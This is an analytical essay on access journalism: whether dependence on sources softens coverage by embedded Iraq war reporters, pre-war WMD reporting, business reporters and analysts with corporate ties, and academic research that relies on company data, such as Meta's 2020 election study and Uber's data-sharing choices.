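Pfau and colleagues favoured shared danger as the explanation for the coverage's tone. They drew on research suggesting that people who face danger together quickly come to trust each other, and that people who live with soldiers take on their values. Reporters' accounts fit this explanation. One said that he and his colleagues were emotionally invested in their unit's success because they knew the people in it. But neither newspaper study measured friendship, trust or exposure to danger. Reporters on aircraft carriers depended on the military for nearly everything but were presumably in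 less danger than those with the infantry, so comparing the two groups would have helped to separate the effects of danger and dependence.

Selection may also explain some of the difference between embedded and independent coverage. Sending an independent reporter with a vehicle and guards was expensive, and mostly elite newspapers and wire services paid for it. Some of the gap in Lindner's sample may therefore reflect differences between outlets such as *USA Today* and the *New York Times*. The reporters may have differed too, since an editor might send a military correspondent to a Marine battalion and an Arabic speaker to Basra. Pfau's and Haigh's teams reduced the differences between outlets by using only four large newspapers, but they didn't report comparisons within each newspaper or follow any reporter before, during and after time with a unit, so they couldn't rule out selection.

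Fear of losing access is central to access journalism, but none of these studies examined whether reporters held back criticism because an officer might send them home. Walton cites a survey of 159 reporters who had covered the war, in which 17.5 percent thought embedded coverage was biased and 90 percent thought it gave only a narrow slice of the conflict. Journalists aren't neutral judges of their profession's bias, but their answers match Lindner's data better than they match the idea that reporters were afraid to criticise.

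### Coverage of Iraqi weapons before the war

The best-known failure of access to government happened in Washington before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 26 May 2004, after inspectors had failed to find the weapons that the Bush administration had given as a reason for war, the *New York Times* published an editors' note acknowledging that some of its reporting had not been as rigorous as it should have been. Many of the problematic articles relied at least partly on Iraqi exiles and defectors who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and American officials who favoured intervention had often eagerly confirmed their claims. The editors added that alarming claims had tended to get prominent display, while articles that questioned them sometimes ran deep inside the paper.

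The note didn't name the reporters, but Judith Miller had written or co-written several of the articles. One source was Ahmad Chalabi, an exile leader. Miller told a colleague, in an email that the *Washington Post* later published, that Chalabi had provided most of the paper's front-page exclusives on Iraqi weapons. Other sources were officials. In September 2002, Miller and Michael Gordon reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that the administration believed were for making nuclear fuel. The editors wrote that this claim had come from the best American intelligence sources available. They added that hints of doubt about the tubes appeared only 1,700 words into the article.

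Meanwhile, Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel were reporting for Knight Ridder, a newspaper chain that owned no paper in Washington or New York. They relied heavily on intelligence, military and diplomatic staff below the top political level, many of whom thought the administration was exaggerating. In early September 2002, Landay reported that officials familiar with the intelligence were worried about how little hard evidence it contained. Their reporting was largely right, but some of the chain's newspapers didn't print it.

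This comparison shows that reporters could find the doubts at the time, so the *Times*'s failure was not simply the result of everyone having the same bad information. It can't show that access caused the failure, because the two organisations also had different editors, readers and reporters. People also remember the pair because one side turned out to be right, and lower-ranking officials are sometimes wrong too. Chalabi could supply exclusives but had no power over access to the American government, so Miller's articles combined two kinds of dependence. Congress's vote to authorise the war in October 2002 would also have narrowed the debate in the press if Bennett's indexing theory is right.

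Good access didn't stop Walter Pincus of the *Washington Post* from doubting the official case. He had covered intelligence for decades and knew many senior people, yet he wrote a sceptical article about the weapons evidence just before the invasion. His access didn't get the article onto the front page, though, and his editors put it on page A17.

Miller told the writer Michael Massing that her job was to tell readers what the government thought about Iraq's arsenal, not to assess the intelligence herself. If she meant it, she may have had no criticism to hold back in exchange for access. An article she wrote in April 2003, while travelling with a military team searching for weapons, is clearer evidence of a bargain. An Iraqi scientist had supposedly told the team that Iraq destroyed chemical weapons just before the war. Under the terms of her access, Miller could not interview him, had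 to wait three days before writing about him, and submitted her article to military officials, who asked her to leave out which chemicals were involved. Her article disclosed these terms, but they still prevented her from checking the claim.

### What access adds, and what reporters find without it

Embedded reporters also produced some of the war's most damaging stories. William Branigin of the *Washington Post* was with the Army's 3rd Infantry Division when soldiers fired on a vehicle carrying an Iraqi family near a checkpoint. The Pentagon said the soldiers had fired warning shots. Branigin reported hearing their captain shout that they had killed a family because they didn't fire a warning shot soon enough. In November 2004, Kevin Sites, working for NBC and embedded with Marines in Fallujah, filmed a Marine shooting a wounded man in a mosque. A reporter who wasn't embedded could hardly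 have witnessed either event.

Soldiers can be frank with people who spend time with them. In CJR's *Blind Spot*, a writer who embedded in Iraq describes meeting a staff sergeant who said the United States lacked a coherent policy for Iraq's political and social problems. The writer came away convinced that embedding was an excellent way to talk to soldiers. Haigh and colleagues' coders also rated embedded articles as more authoritative, by 5.24 to 4.76 on a seven-point scale. The coders were judging how expert an article seemed and didn't check whether it was accurate.

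The Project for Excellence in Journalism studied embedded television reports from three of the war's first six days. It classified 94 percent of them as mainly factual and concluded that embedding served Americans better than the press pools of 1991 had. The study didn't include reports from journalists who traveled independently, so it couldn't show whether embedding was better than letting reporters travel freely.

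Other reporters have held powerful institutions to account without help from the people in charge. CJR's *Access Isn't Everything* (2026) describes the *Boston Globe*'s 2002 investigation of sexual abuse in the Catholic Church. Boston's cardinal refused to meet the reporters or look at their questions. The reporters used court records and interviews with victims, lawyers and advocates, and the cardinal resigned that December. CJR's other examples include Dana Priest's nearly two years of work for the *Washington Post* on the growth of secret counterterrorism units. The same issue of CJR also covers Pentagon reporters who kept doing essential work after the department restricted their access.

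Most of these reporters had access, but it didn't come from top officials. Government employees who were angry about wasted money let Priest see inside secret buildings. Jason Leopold of Bloomberg says that to him, "access means access to documents", and that records have become harder to get under the Freedom of Information Act. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica told CJR that ProPublica's reputation as a place for whistleblowers has made senior officials harder to reach. He said officials still often respond when reporters bring them facts they can't deny.

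CJR chose investigations that succeeded. Reporters who gave up because nobody would talk or release a file had no article to include, so these cases show that outsiders can expose serious wrongdoing but not how often they do. The investigations also depended on information the institution hadn't provided, which the *Globe* got from court files and Priest from unhappy employees. When a secret leaves no public record and everyone who knows it stays quiet, a reporter without the institution's cooperation may have nothing to publish.

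Together, the studies of Iraq give good evidence that the terms of access shape which events reporters cover and whom they quote. An army that controls where reporters go may therefore be able to influence coverage without threatening them. The evidence that access makes reporters' tone more favourable is moderate at best, because the differences were mostly small and the newspaper studies relied on military coders. Some telling individual cases suggest that reporters hold back criticism of a government to protect their access, but there is no good measurement of this.

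## Does access soften what reporters and analysts say about companies?

Business reporters and stock analysts both get much of their information from company managers. Researchers have looked for favouritism in their work by comparing what they wrote with companies' quarterly earnings, daily share prices and takeover outcomes. CXO Advisory, a firm that reviews investment research, summarises a survey in which 63 percent of financial journalists said they were very likely to use private contacts with management when covering a company. Only 49 percent said the same of the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

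### Favours and cut-offs

Most of the evidence that executives reward and punish reporters comes from surveys by the management researcher James Westphal and his co-authors. For *Avoiding Bad Press*, Westphal and David Deephouse asked whether chief executives courted journalists or cut them off. They also asked whether a journalist knew of other reporters who had lost access to a particular chief executive. This let them compare what the journalist knew with what the journalist wrote about that executive's company, as a rough test for self-censorship.

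*Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press* (Westphal, Park and colleagues, 2012) used the same measures in a larger project. Of 800 chief executives of American companies with more than $100 million in sales, 367 agreed to answer questionnaires between 1999 and 2007. Around each earnings announcement, the project also surveyed up to three journalists who had covered the company in the past year, and about 42 percent responded. Three coders then counted each journalist's negative statements about the company's leadership. This gave 13,545 observations, each pairing a company with a journalist.

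Their results suggest that awareness of cut-offs deters criticism, but only weakly on average. A journalist whose awareness was one standard deviation above the mean made about 2 percent fewer negative statements, or 3 percent fewer when the company had just missed analysts' earnings forecasts. The average journalist made only 2.4 such statements in the period, so a 3 percent drop is about one fewer statement per 14 journalists. Courtship by the chief executive was associated with a somewhat larger drop of 3.5 to 6 percent. These figures are a rough guide, because Westphal and colleagues included both measures only as controls while testing something else. The average effect could also be small even if a few reporters dropped important stories.

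The cut-offs also may not have caused the milder coverage. A reporter who talks to people at a company every week will hear about other reporters being cut off sooner than most, but may write more gently for another reason, such as liking the people there.

### Executives who defend each other

The 2012 study was mainly about a subtler kind of influence. When a company's earnings disappoint, chief executives elsewhere in the industry sometimes tell reporters that its leader has a good strategy, or that the economy is to blame. They did this about three times each over two years. They were more likely to defend someone who had defended them or who had a reputation for defending others. Whether they thought the other executive was to blame for the poor results did not predict what they told reporters.

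In the survey, 92 percent of journalists considered these remarks only slightly self-serving or not self-serving at all, whereas 83 percent thought executives' remarks about their own companies were somewhat or extremely self-serving. Of the executives who learned that another executive had defended them, 43 percent heard it from the journalist. Westphal and colleagues found preliminary evidence that journalists passed on these compliments to flatter the executive and show that they could be trusted, as one would expect of people who need further interviews.

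The study reports that after a company missed its forecasts, four more supportive remarks from other executives cut a journalist's negative statements by about 74 percent. The published coefficient doesn't seem to support an effect that large. In the type of model the study used, a coefficient of −0.025 per remark means that four remarks multiply the expected number of negative statements by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, a fall of 10 percent. The study also reports a 23 percent effect for an executive's remarks about his own company, but the coefficient implies only 3 percent. Westphal and colleagues may have scaled the variables in a way their tables don't show. Until someone explains the gap, it is safer to rely on the direction of these effects than on their size.

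In *Persona Non Grata?*, Shani and Westphal (2016) found that when a journalist wrote negatively about a company's leadership, leaders of other companies tended to distance themselves from the journalist. They were especially likely to do so if they were friends of the criticised executive, resembled that executive demographically, or identified strongly with other corporate leaders. Shani and Westphal concluded that this distancing strongly influenced the journalist's later coverage of every company on the beat, and found that the influence depended on whether the journalist was early or late in a career.

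If this is right, having many sources protects a reporter less than it seems to. A reporter with access to twenty companies can lose access to several of them over one critical article if their leaders all avoid the same critic.

### Have other researchers confirmed the surveys?

Westphal is an author of all three studies, and the 2012 study took its measures of courtship and cut-offs from the earlier one, so they aren't independent confirmations of each other. No separate team seems to have replicated the deterrence result. Response rates were high for such busy people, and Westphal and colleagues found no problem when they tested whether the executives and journalists who answered differed from those who didn't. But a survey can't easily correct for what executives leave out about their own conduct, particularly attempts to manipulate the press.

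Other research supports the claim that companies retaliate. Xu cites a survey published in 2022 by Call and colleagues in which financial journalists reported that companies often reacted badly to unfavourable articles. Companies can also retaliate in ways other than cutting off access. Nieman Reports' *Corporations Work Hard to Prevent Reporting* describes how Boeing pressed the *Seattle Times* in the early 1990s to reassign Byron Acohido, who had written about rudder failures on the 737. The newspaper refused. The National Transportation Safety Board later recommended changes to the rudder system, and Acohido won a Pulitzer Prize in 1997. Boeing's failure to get him reassigned suggests that a supportive editor can matter as much as a cooperative source.

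### Two newspapers, one takeover

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of surveys by studying the articles themselves, as Dyck and Zingales did in *The Media and Asset Prices* (2003). Companies often publish two earnings figures, one that follows standard accounting rules and a more flattering one that leaves out certain costs. Dyck and Zingales found that share prices responded more to whichever figure the press emphasised, especially when few analysts followed the company. This is good evidence that a reporter's emphasis matters to investors, but much weaker evidence about the effect of access, since a reporter might repeat the company's preferred figure out of haste.

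Xu looked directly at three kinds of ties between reporters and companies. The main sample has 651 takeover bids by American public companies between 1997 and 2016, each covered by both the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, for a total of 1,302 articles. A reporter had a working relationship with the bidder if they had written at least two articles in the past year about that company alone. A school tie meant that the reporter and the chief executive had attended the same university, and a social media tie meant that they followed each other on Twitter. About 27 percent of the articles came from reporters with a working relationship, about 2 percent from reporters with a school tie, and less than 1 percent from reporters with a Twitter tie.

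Xu measured tone by the share of words in each article found in a standard dictionary of negative financial terms, such as "loss", "failure" and "unable". The average was 1.40 percent. Articles by reporters with a working relationship scored 0.51 percentage points lower than the other newspaper's article about the same bid, a reduction of about 37 percent. In a 1,000-word article, that means about nine negative words instead of 14. The gap was just as large when Xu compared reporters with their own usual tone, so it is unlikely that companies simply attract reporters who usually write more positively.

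The estimates for school and Twitter ties, 20 and 59 percent, rest on so few articles that Xu advises against reading much into them. That is unfortunate, because the school tie is the cleanest of the three measures, since reporters didn't choose their universities in order to cover a merger decades later.

Xu also collected 378 articles about companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud. On average, 5 percent of the words in these articles were negative. The share was 0.79 percentage points lower when the reporter had a working relationship, a reduction of about 16 percent, which is less than half the proportional effect for takeovers. Reporters may be less able to soften their coverage when a regulator has already made the accusation.

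### Is it access that Xu measured?

The biggest problem with these results is that Xu measured a "working relationship" only by counting earlier articles, and didn't observe whether anyone at the company returned the reporter's calls. A reporter who writes about PepsiCo ten times in a year probably does talk to its managers, but also knows the company better than a colleague who covers mergers in general. The specialist may write about how the purchase fits the company's plans, while the mergers reporter writes about the debt and the risk of a failed bid. Their articles would then differ in tone even if neither reporter cared about access.

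Xu tried to get around this by using cases in which a company's only regular reporter left for a more senior post at another outlet within six months before a bid. These job changes gave estimated reductions of 0.19 and 0.32 points, depending on the controls. The ordinary method gives a reduction of 0.51 points on the same 320 articles, though Xu describes the job-change results as close to the main estimate. Relative to the average article, the job changes imply about 13 to 23 percent fewer negative words, compared with 37 percent under the ordinary method. There were only ten such job changes, so a few unusual ones could have moved the result a lot.

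Even a perfect version of this test would show only that a familiar reporter writes more gently than a replacement, not why. If the replacement will never need the company again, the repeated-choice model would predict the same gap. If the replacement needs the company just as much but doesn't know anyone there yet, the gap would point to liking rather than fear.

Xu also found suggestive differences in the text of the articles. Reporters with a working relationship quoted the bidder's chief executive more often, used fewer numbers, and used more words that express uncertainty. They included 0.145 more quotations per article, or about one extra quotation in every seven articles. Xu reports this as a 15 percent increase, but the regression measures the number of quotations, not a percentage change. Likewise, the share of words expressing uncertainty was higher by about 0.11 percentage points,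 not 11 percent. Xu interprets the vaguer language as a sign of lower accuracy, but nobody checked the articles for errors. A vague article can be accurate, and a careful specialist might use more uncertain wording than a colleague in a hurry.

The favouritism also seemed to extend to companies one step away. Among 6,988 articles about companies whose executives sat on a bidder's board, reporters with ties to the bidder used 0.39 points fewer negative words than others writing about the same company in the same month. Xu's separate study of newspaper archives fits Shani and Westphal's picture of executives who look out for each other. It doesn't confirm their account of punishment, because Xu measured friendly ties and not the loss of them.

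Some evidence also favours reporters. *The Hidden Face of the Media* (Li, 2015) examined 296,497 *Wall Street Journal* articles and found that those by experienced, well-regarded journalists contained more information about companies' future earnings. Experience usually brings contacts, so some of that information may have come from insiders. A reporter could be both better informed and more lenient, and a measure of tone would detect only the leniency.

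### Share prices and later jobs

When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter with a working relationship covered a bid, the bidder's shares outperformed other bidders' shares by about 1.6 percentage points over the day of publication and the next day. They then underperformed by 2.5 points through the fortieth trading day. Xu found no reliable difference between the two groups over the whole period.

This reversal is the study's best evidence that the explanation is favouritism rather than information. But Xu found it by comparing different companies making different bids, so it lacks the control in the comparison of tone, where both newspapers covered the same event. Most of the articles also appeared within two days of the company's announcement, which makes it hard to separate investors' response to the article from their response to the bid.

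Bids with friendly coverage also attracted more rival offers, and the bidders more often raised their price. Xu does not claim that the articles caused either.

Xu then followed 555 journalists' careers. Those with ties to companies were 11 percentage points more likely to leave for a job in industry, and 17 points more likely to take one in an industry they had been connected to. The second figure may partly reflect how Xu defined the outcome, since a reporter with no ties has no connected industry to join. If the first figure is right, some reporters may have covered companies gently in the hope of being hired by them. That is a conflict of interest, but it isn't access journalism, and guaranteeing reporters access would not remove it.

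The surveys provide direct evidence of favours and cut-offs among reporters, if respondents' accounts can be trusted. Self-censorship is inferred from the finding that reporters who knew about cut-offs tended to write more mildly. None of these researchers compared a reporter's draft with the published article or found a reporter who admitted dropping a particular criticism, and none could separate the effect of fear from that of friendship.

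### Analysts and the managers they need

Stock analysts offer a better test, because their forecasts can later be checked against results. Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and advise clients to buy, hold or sell the shares. They have long depended on conversations with managers to make their forecasts accurate. If managers favour friendly analysts, those analysts' forecasts should become more accurate.

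*Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) tested this by comparing each analyst's accuracy with that of other analysts following the same company, before and after the analyst issued a recommendation. Analysts who issued more favourable recommendations became relatively more accurate afterwards than those who issued less favourable ones. The simplest explanation is that managers told these analysts more. But the study did not observe managers' private conversations, and analysts may also work harder on a share after recommending it.

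In *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* (2006), Ke and Yu found a similar reward for a particular kind of bias. Some analysts issued an optimistic forecast early on and then a pessimistic one just before the results, which let the company beat expectations. These analysts were more accurate than others and less likely to lose their jobs. The pattern held whether or not the analyst's employer also did investment banking, so the wish to earn banking fees from the companies being rated probably can't explain it. The finding also means that accuracy isn't proof of independence, since an analyst can shade one forecast to please a manager and use what the manager says to improve the next.

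Companies hold conference calls after announcing their earnings, where anyone can observe who gets to ask a question, and managers can influence who does. In *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts During Earnings Conference Calls* (2008), Mayew found from call transcripts that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Sceptical analysts might not have tried to ask, but that could be because managers had ignored them on earlier calls.

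Cohen, Lou and Malloy found in *Casting Conference Calls* (2020) that companies that called disproportionately on optimistic analysts later had more disappointing earnings and more corrections to their accounts. Managers seem to have avoided difficult questions when they had something to hide.

Westphal and Clement supplied the survey evidence in *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts* (2008). Executives did personal and professional favours for analysts around the time of bad news, and analysts who received them were less likely to downgrade the company. Analysts who did downgrade it risked losing both favours and access, and other analysts who knew about this became more reluctant to downgrade. The argument is nearly the same as the one Westphal later made about journalists, and it has the same limits. For analysts, though, Mayew's transcripts also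 support the claim that managers ration access, and they don't depend on anyone's memory or candour.

### Regulation Fair Disclosure

In August 2000, the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure (Reg FD), partly because managers could use private information to reward favourable analysts, who might then feel pressure to stay favourable. The rule, which took effect that October, applies when a company gives important non-public information to certain people, mainly market professionals and shareholders who might trade on it. The company must publish the information at the same time if it shared it on purpose, or promptly if it shared it by accident.

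The rule let researchers see what happened when one kind of access became less valuable. In Chen and Matsumoto's data, the advantage of analysts with favourable recommendations disappeared after the rule took effect. *Sell-Side School Ties* (2010), by Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, found an even clearer change among analysts who had attended the same university as a company's senior managers. Before the rule, these analysts' recommendations earned 9.36 percentage points a year more than other analysts' recommendations, but afterwards the difference was close to zero.

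American markets changed in many other ways at about that time, including the bursting of the technology bubble and new rules that limited analysts' involvement in investment banking. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy therefore also looked at Britain, which had not changed its disclosure rules in the same way, and found that school ties stayed valuable there. That makes it much more likely that Reg FD caused the change in the United States.

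Their result also suggests that close ties to management do not always make coverage worse. Before Reg FD, analysts with school ties to management gave better advice than their competitors, and investors who followed it benefited. The rule removed much of that advantage. Xu's connected reporters, by contrast, seem to have written articles that misled investors for a few weeks. Perhaps clients punish an analyst for a bad recommendation more reliably than readers punish a reporter for a gentle article.

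Researchers disagree about how much the market lost under Regulation FD. In *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (2003), Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang found no sign that investors were worse informed before earnings announcements, and they found that companies volunteered more public forecasts. But in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (2007), Gomes, Gorton and Madureira found that analysts shifted their attention away from small companies, which then had to pay more to raise money. A large company can replace a private conversation with a public announcement that many people will read, but private briefings may have been the main reason analysts covered small companies at all.

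Private contact continued after Reg FD because the rule doesn't prohibit meetings. A manager may still explain public information or give a minor detail that is useful only to an analyst who already knows a lot. For *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015), Brown, Call and colleagues surveyed 365 analysts, who rated private communication with management as more useful for their earnings forecasts than their own primary research or the company's latest annual and quarterly reports. In *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014), Green, Jame and colleagues studied conferences where brokerage firms introduce company managers to investors. Analysts at the host firms made more accurate forecasts than other analysts, and their recommendation changes moved share prices more.

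Managers can therefore still reward an analyst with their time, even if they can no longer legally hand over next quarter's earnings. They can also choose whose questions to answer on a conference call. And the rule doesn't cover what companies tell journalists, so an executive can still give a friendly reporter an exclusive.

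## What happened when academics depended on a company's data?

Reporters and stock analysts can usually learn something about a company from its competitors, former staff or public filings. Academics who study how a social media feed affects its users have fewer alternatives, because the company holds the records of what people saw and normally controls the feed. In the best-known attempt to overcome this limit, the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, outside academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. The team let an observer sit in on its meetings, so outsiders know much more about this partnership than about most.

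### Who controlled what

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others to join them. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They also declined to become temporary employees, which is how academics often get to work with a platform's data. As a result, only Meta's staff could handle the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran an analysis.

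The academics had strong rights over the papers themselves. Under the terms described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block any result. They registered the plan before the data were available and released it with the paper, so readers could check whether the paper left out any planned test. Other researchers can apply to the University of Michigan to use a version of the data with identities removed.

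Meta could still refuse requests that it thought would endanger users' privacy or break the law.

### What the first papers found

The first four papers came out in July 2023, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*. Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Facebook showed half of the users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2 percent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

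Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), the team behind *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the algorithm's selection. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In another experiment, removing reshared posts reduced users' knowledge of the news without significantly affecting polarisation.

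In the remaining paper, which was less favorable to Meta, González-Bailón and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives saw largely separate political news on Facebook, and claimed that the algorithm increased the separation. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a 2023 letter in *Science*, objected that the evidence did not show the algorithm had this effect. If the letter is right, the researchers made a mistake that put the company holding their data in a worse light, whereas fear of losing access would predict mistakes in its favor.

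### "Independence by permission"

The observer was Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in the team's meetings and conducted 41 interviews with its members. In *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but argued that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

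He explained this verdict to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He thought the academics had protected their conclusions well. When they disagreed with Meta's researchers about methods, as they often did, the academics made the final decision. Some of them had criticised the company for years. The academics also hired their own press team and refused to discuss with Meta's press team how to describe the results.

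Meta's public relations staff could also describe the results. The company wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers appeared, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and Democracy* (2023), Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought parts of the statement went beyond the papers, and *Science* also objected to it. Hardly anyone had claimed that Facebook was the only cause, and Nyhan and colleagues had warned that their experiment could not measure the effects of using Facebook for years.

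Wagner was more worried about the earlier stages of the research, when Meta limited what academics could study. Some wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta would not allow experiments that might create new engineering options for Facebook. It was also reluctant to let researchers read people's posts, although it would share totals, such as how many people had liked a piece of misinformation.

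The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. For one *Science* paper, the academics had asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have used network data after all. When an academic objected, the researcher explained that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

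Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments before the other papers, and told Wagner they expected those experiments to show the smallest effects. The academics had innocent reasons to agree, since experiments were quicker to analyse and editors of leading journals like them. But they could have started with a paper describing everything people saw on Facebook, which its lead author, an assistant professor, needed for tenure. Instead, the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook had changed people's minds. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released another of the project's papers in May 2025, long after most of that attention had passed.

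One member of the team did not share Wagner's view of the partnership and called the studies "a successful model" for producing credible evidence while protecting privacy, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Both judgments can be right, because a partnership can produce credible answers even if the company limits the questions researchers can ask.

### The algorithm changed during the experiment

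In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out a problem with the comparison. Guess and colleagues had compared the newest-first feed with Facebook's usual algorithm, but Meta changed that algorithm partway through the study. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

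The omission affects the finding that people saw 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content on the algorithmic feed than on the newest-first feed. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election. In a rough calculation, if the newest-first feed scores 100 for untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed scores 59.1. Undoing a 24 percent fall gives 59.1/0.76, or about 78, so the reduction would be 22 percent instead of 41 percent. Because the period after election day was only a little over half of the experiment, the reduction over the whole experiment would be nearer 32 percent.

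These figures are only illustrative. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. The emergency changes may not have caused the whole fall, but a surge of false claims after the election could also have hidden part of their effect.

*Science* published the critique with a reply from the original authors and an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (2024), by its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, and Valda Vinson. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the authors agreed that readers should not apply their results to algorithms used at other times. They noted their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results, and maintained that their overall conclusions stood. Meta told Thorp it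 had been forthcoming about the changes. Wagner told him that Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

The academics probably didn't omit the changes to please Meta. They had chosen their comparison in advance, and there is no sign that they knew of a problem and hid it. Missing information is a better explanation. The existence of the changes was public, so the team could have mentioned them without Meta's help, but the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it. They don't show that Meta did so, and a disputed election was reason enough for emergency measures.

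Some of the difficulty would remain even if Meta disclosed everything. According to a summary of his critique in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments.

Bagchi and colleagues depended on Meta too. The company didn't fund them or review their paper, but they got their data through an agreement with it. When they wrote the paper, Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022.

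### Do economists please the owners of their data?

The economist Luigi Zingales has extended his argument about financial journalists to his own profession. Economists often say that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate because they need information from those industries, deal with them constantly and may later want to work in them. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales points out that economists have many of the same incentives. A company's private data can give a researcher an advantage over other researchers, and to get it, economists "have to develop a reputation to treat their sources nicely".

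Zingales offers some evidence that economists favour management. Papers with conclusions favourable to managers are more likely to appear in economics journals and to be cited, and business school faculty write more of them than other economists do. But this doesn't show that access to data is the cause, because business school professors also teach managers and may consult for them, and some of the favourable papers may be better. A direct test would compare papers that the same economists wrote with and without a company's private data.

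Zingales found a clearer example in the ride-hailing company Uber, one that doesn't depend on economists favoring anyone. In *Uber and the Sherlock Holmes Principle*, he describes a working paper by John Barrios and co-authors, who found that traffic deaths rose by 3 percent when Uber and its competitor Lyft entered a city, which would amount to almost 1,000 more deaths a year across the country. Without the companies' data, they couldn't tell whether the cause was more traffic, worse drivers or something else. Uber called the study flawed. Zingales publicly invited both companies to share their data with the researchers, and a year later neither had responded.

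However, Uber had shared data for a study of flexible working hours, which two academics wrote with current and former Uber employees. They found that flexibility more than doubled the benefit drivers got from the work. The *Journal of Political Economy*, whose editors included a former chief economist of Uber, accepted the paper. Uber could check only that the paper did not present confidential information misleadingly, and could not dispute the findings. Zingales considers the paper well executed and its results credible.

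He thinks Uber could predict which study was safe to support. If flexible hours turned out to be very valuable, the company would have a strong argument against labour regulation. If they turned out to be worth little, the result would be dull and few people would read it. A study of traffic deaths could only cause trouble. A company that chooses studies this way can leave the public with one-sided research even if every paper is honest and correct.

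Zingales goes too far when he concludes from the companies' silence that Barrios and his co-authors must be right. A company's refusal to share data is some evidence that it expects bad news, but it can't establish what the data would show. The company might fear lawsuits, or it might not know the answer and have more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news.

The academics who worked with Uber and Meta controlled their own conclusions, but the companies controlled much of what they could study. The embedded reporters in Iraq had a similar problem because they could not go where they liked. A right to publish doesn't solve this problem, and it wouldn't solve it for outside evaluators if an AI lab decided which models and risks they could examine.

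### Industry ties across the field

Published research on social media shows some signs of the same problem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recently enough that the journal's rules required disclosure. It found such ties in 49 percent of the papers, but a reader could identify a link to industry in only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such ties.

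Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had any industry tie, and the most-connected tenth accounted for 79 percent of the years of funding and collaboration. But almost everyone with six or more papers in the sample had a tie. About a third of the academic editors did too, so researchers with industry ties often help decide whose work these journals publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose some links of their own. For example, two of the four belong to a centre that has received funding and cloud computing credits from Microsoft.

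Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. This is what one would expect if companies preferred to support studies of users' behaviour over studies of their products. The researchers did not test whether authors with ties reached milder conclusions than others working on the same topic, so the study can't show that ties softened anyone's conclusions. They also couldn't tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or had chosen people whose interests already suited them.

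Other industries have influenced research by funding it, but *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* (2026) argues that social media companies have an additional advantage. A scientist who distrusts a food or drug company's study can often collect new data, whereas a platform's records exist only inside the company.

Researchers can sometimes run experiments without the platform's help. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes a commentary by Tucker and Jenny Allen on one such experiment. The researchers who ran it reported that changing how prominently a feed showed partisan animosity altered affective polarisation. They tested a different change from the ones in the 2020 study, so their experiment doesn't show that the 2020 results were wrong. But it suggests that what researchers find may depend on which changes they are free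 to try.

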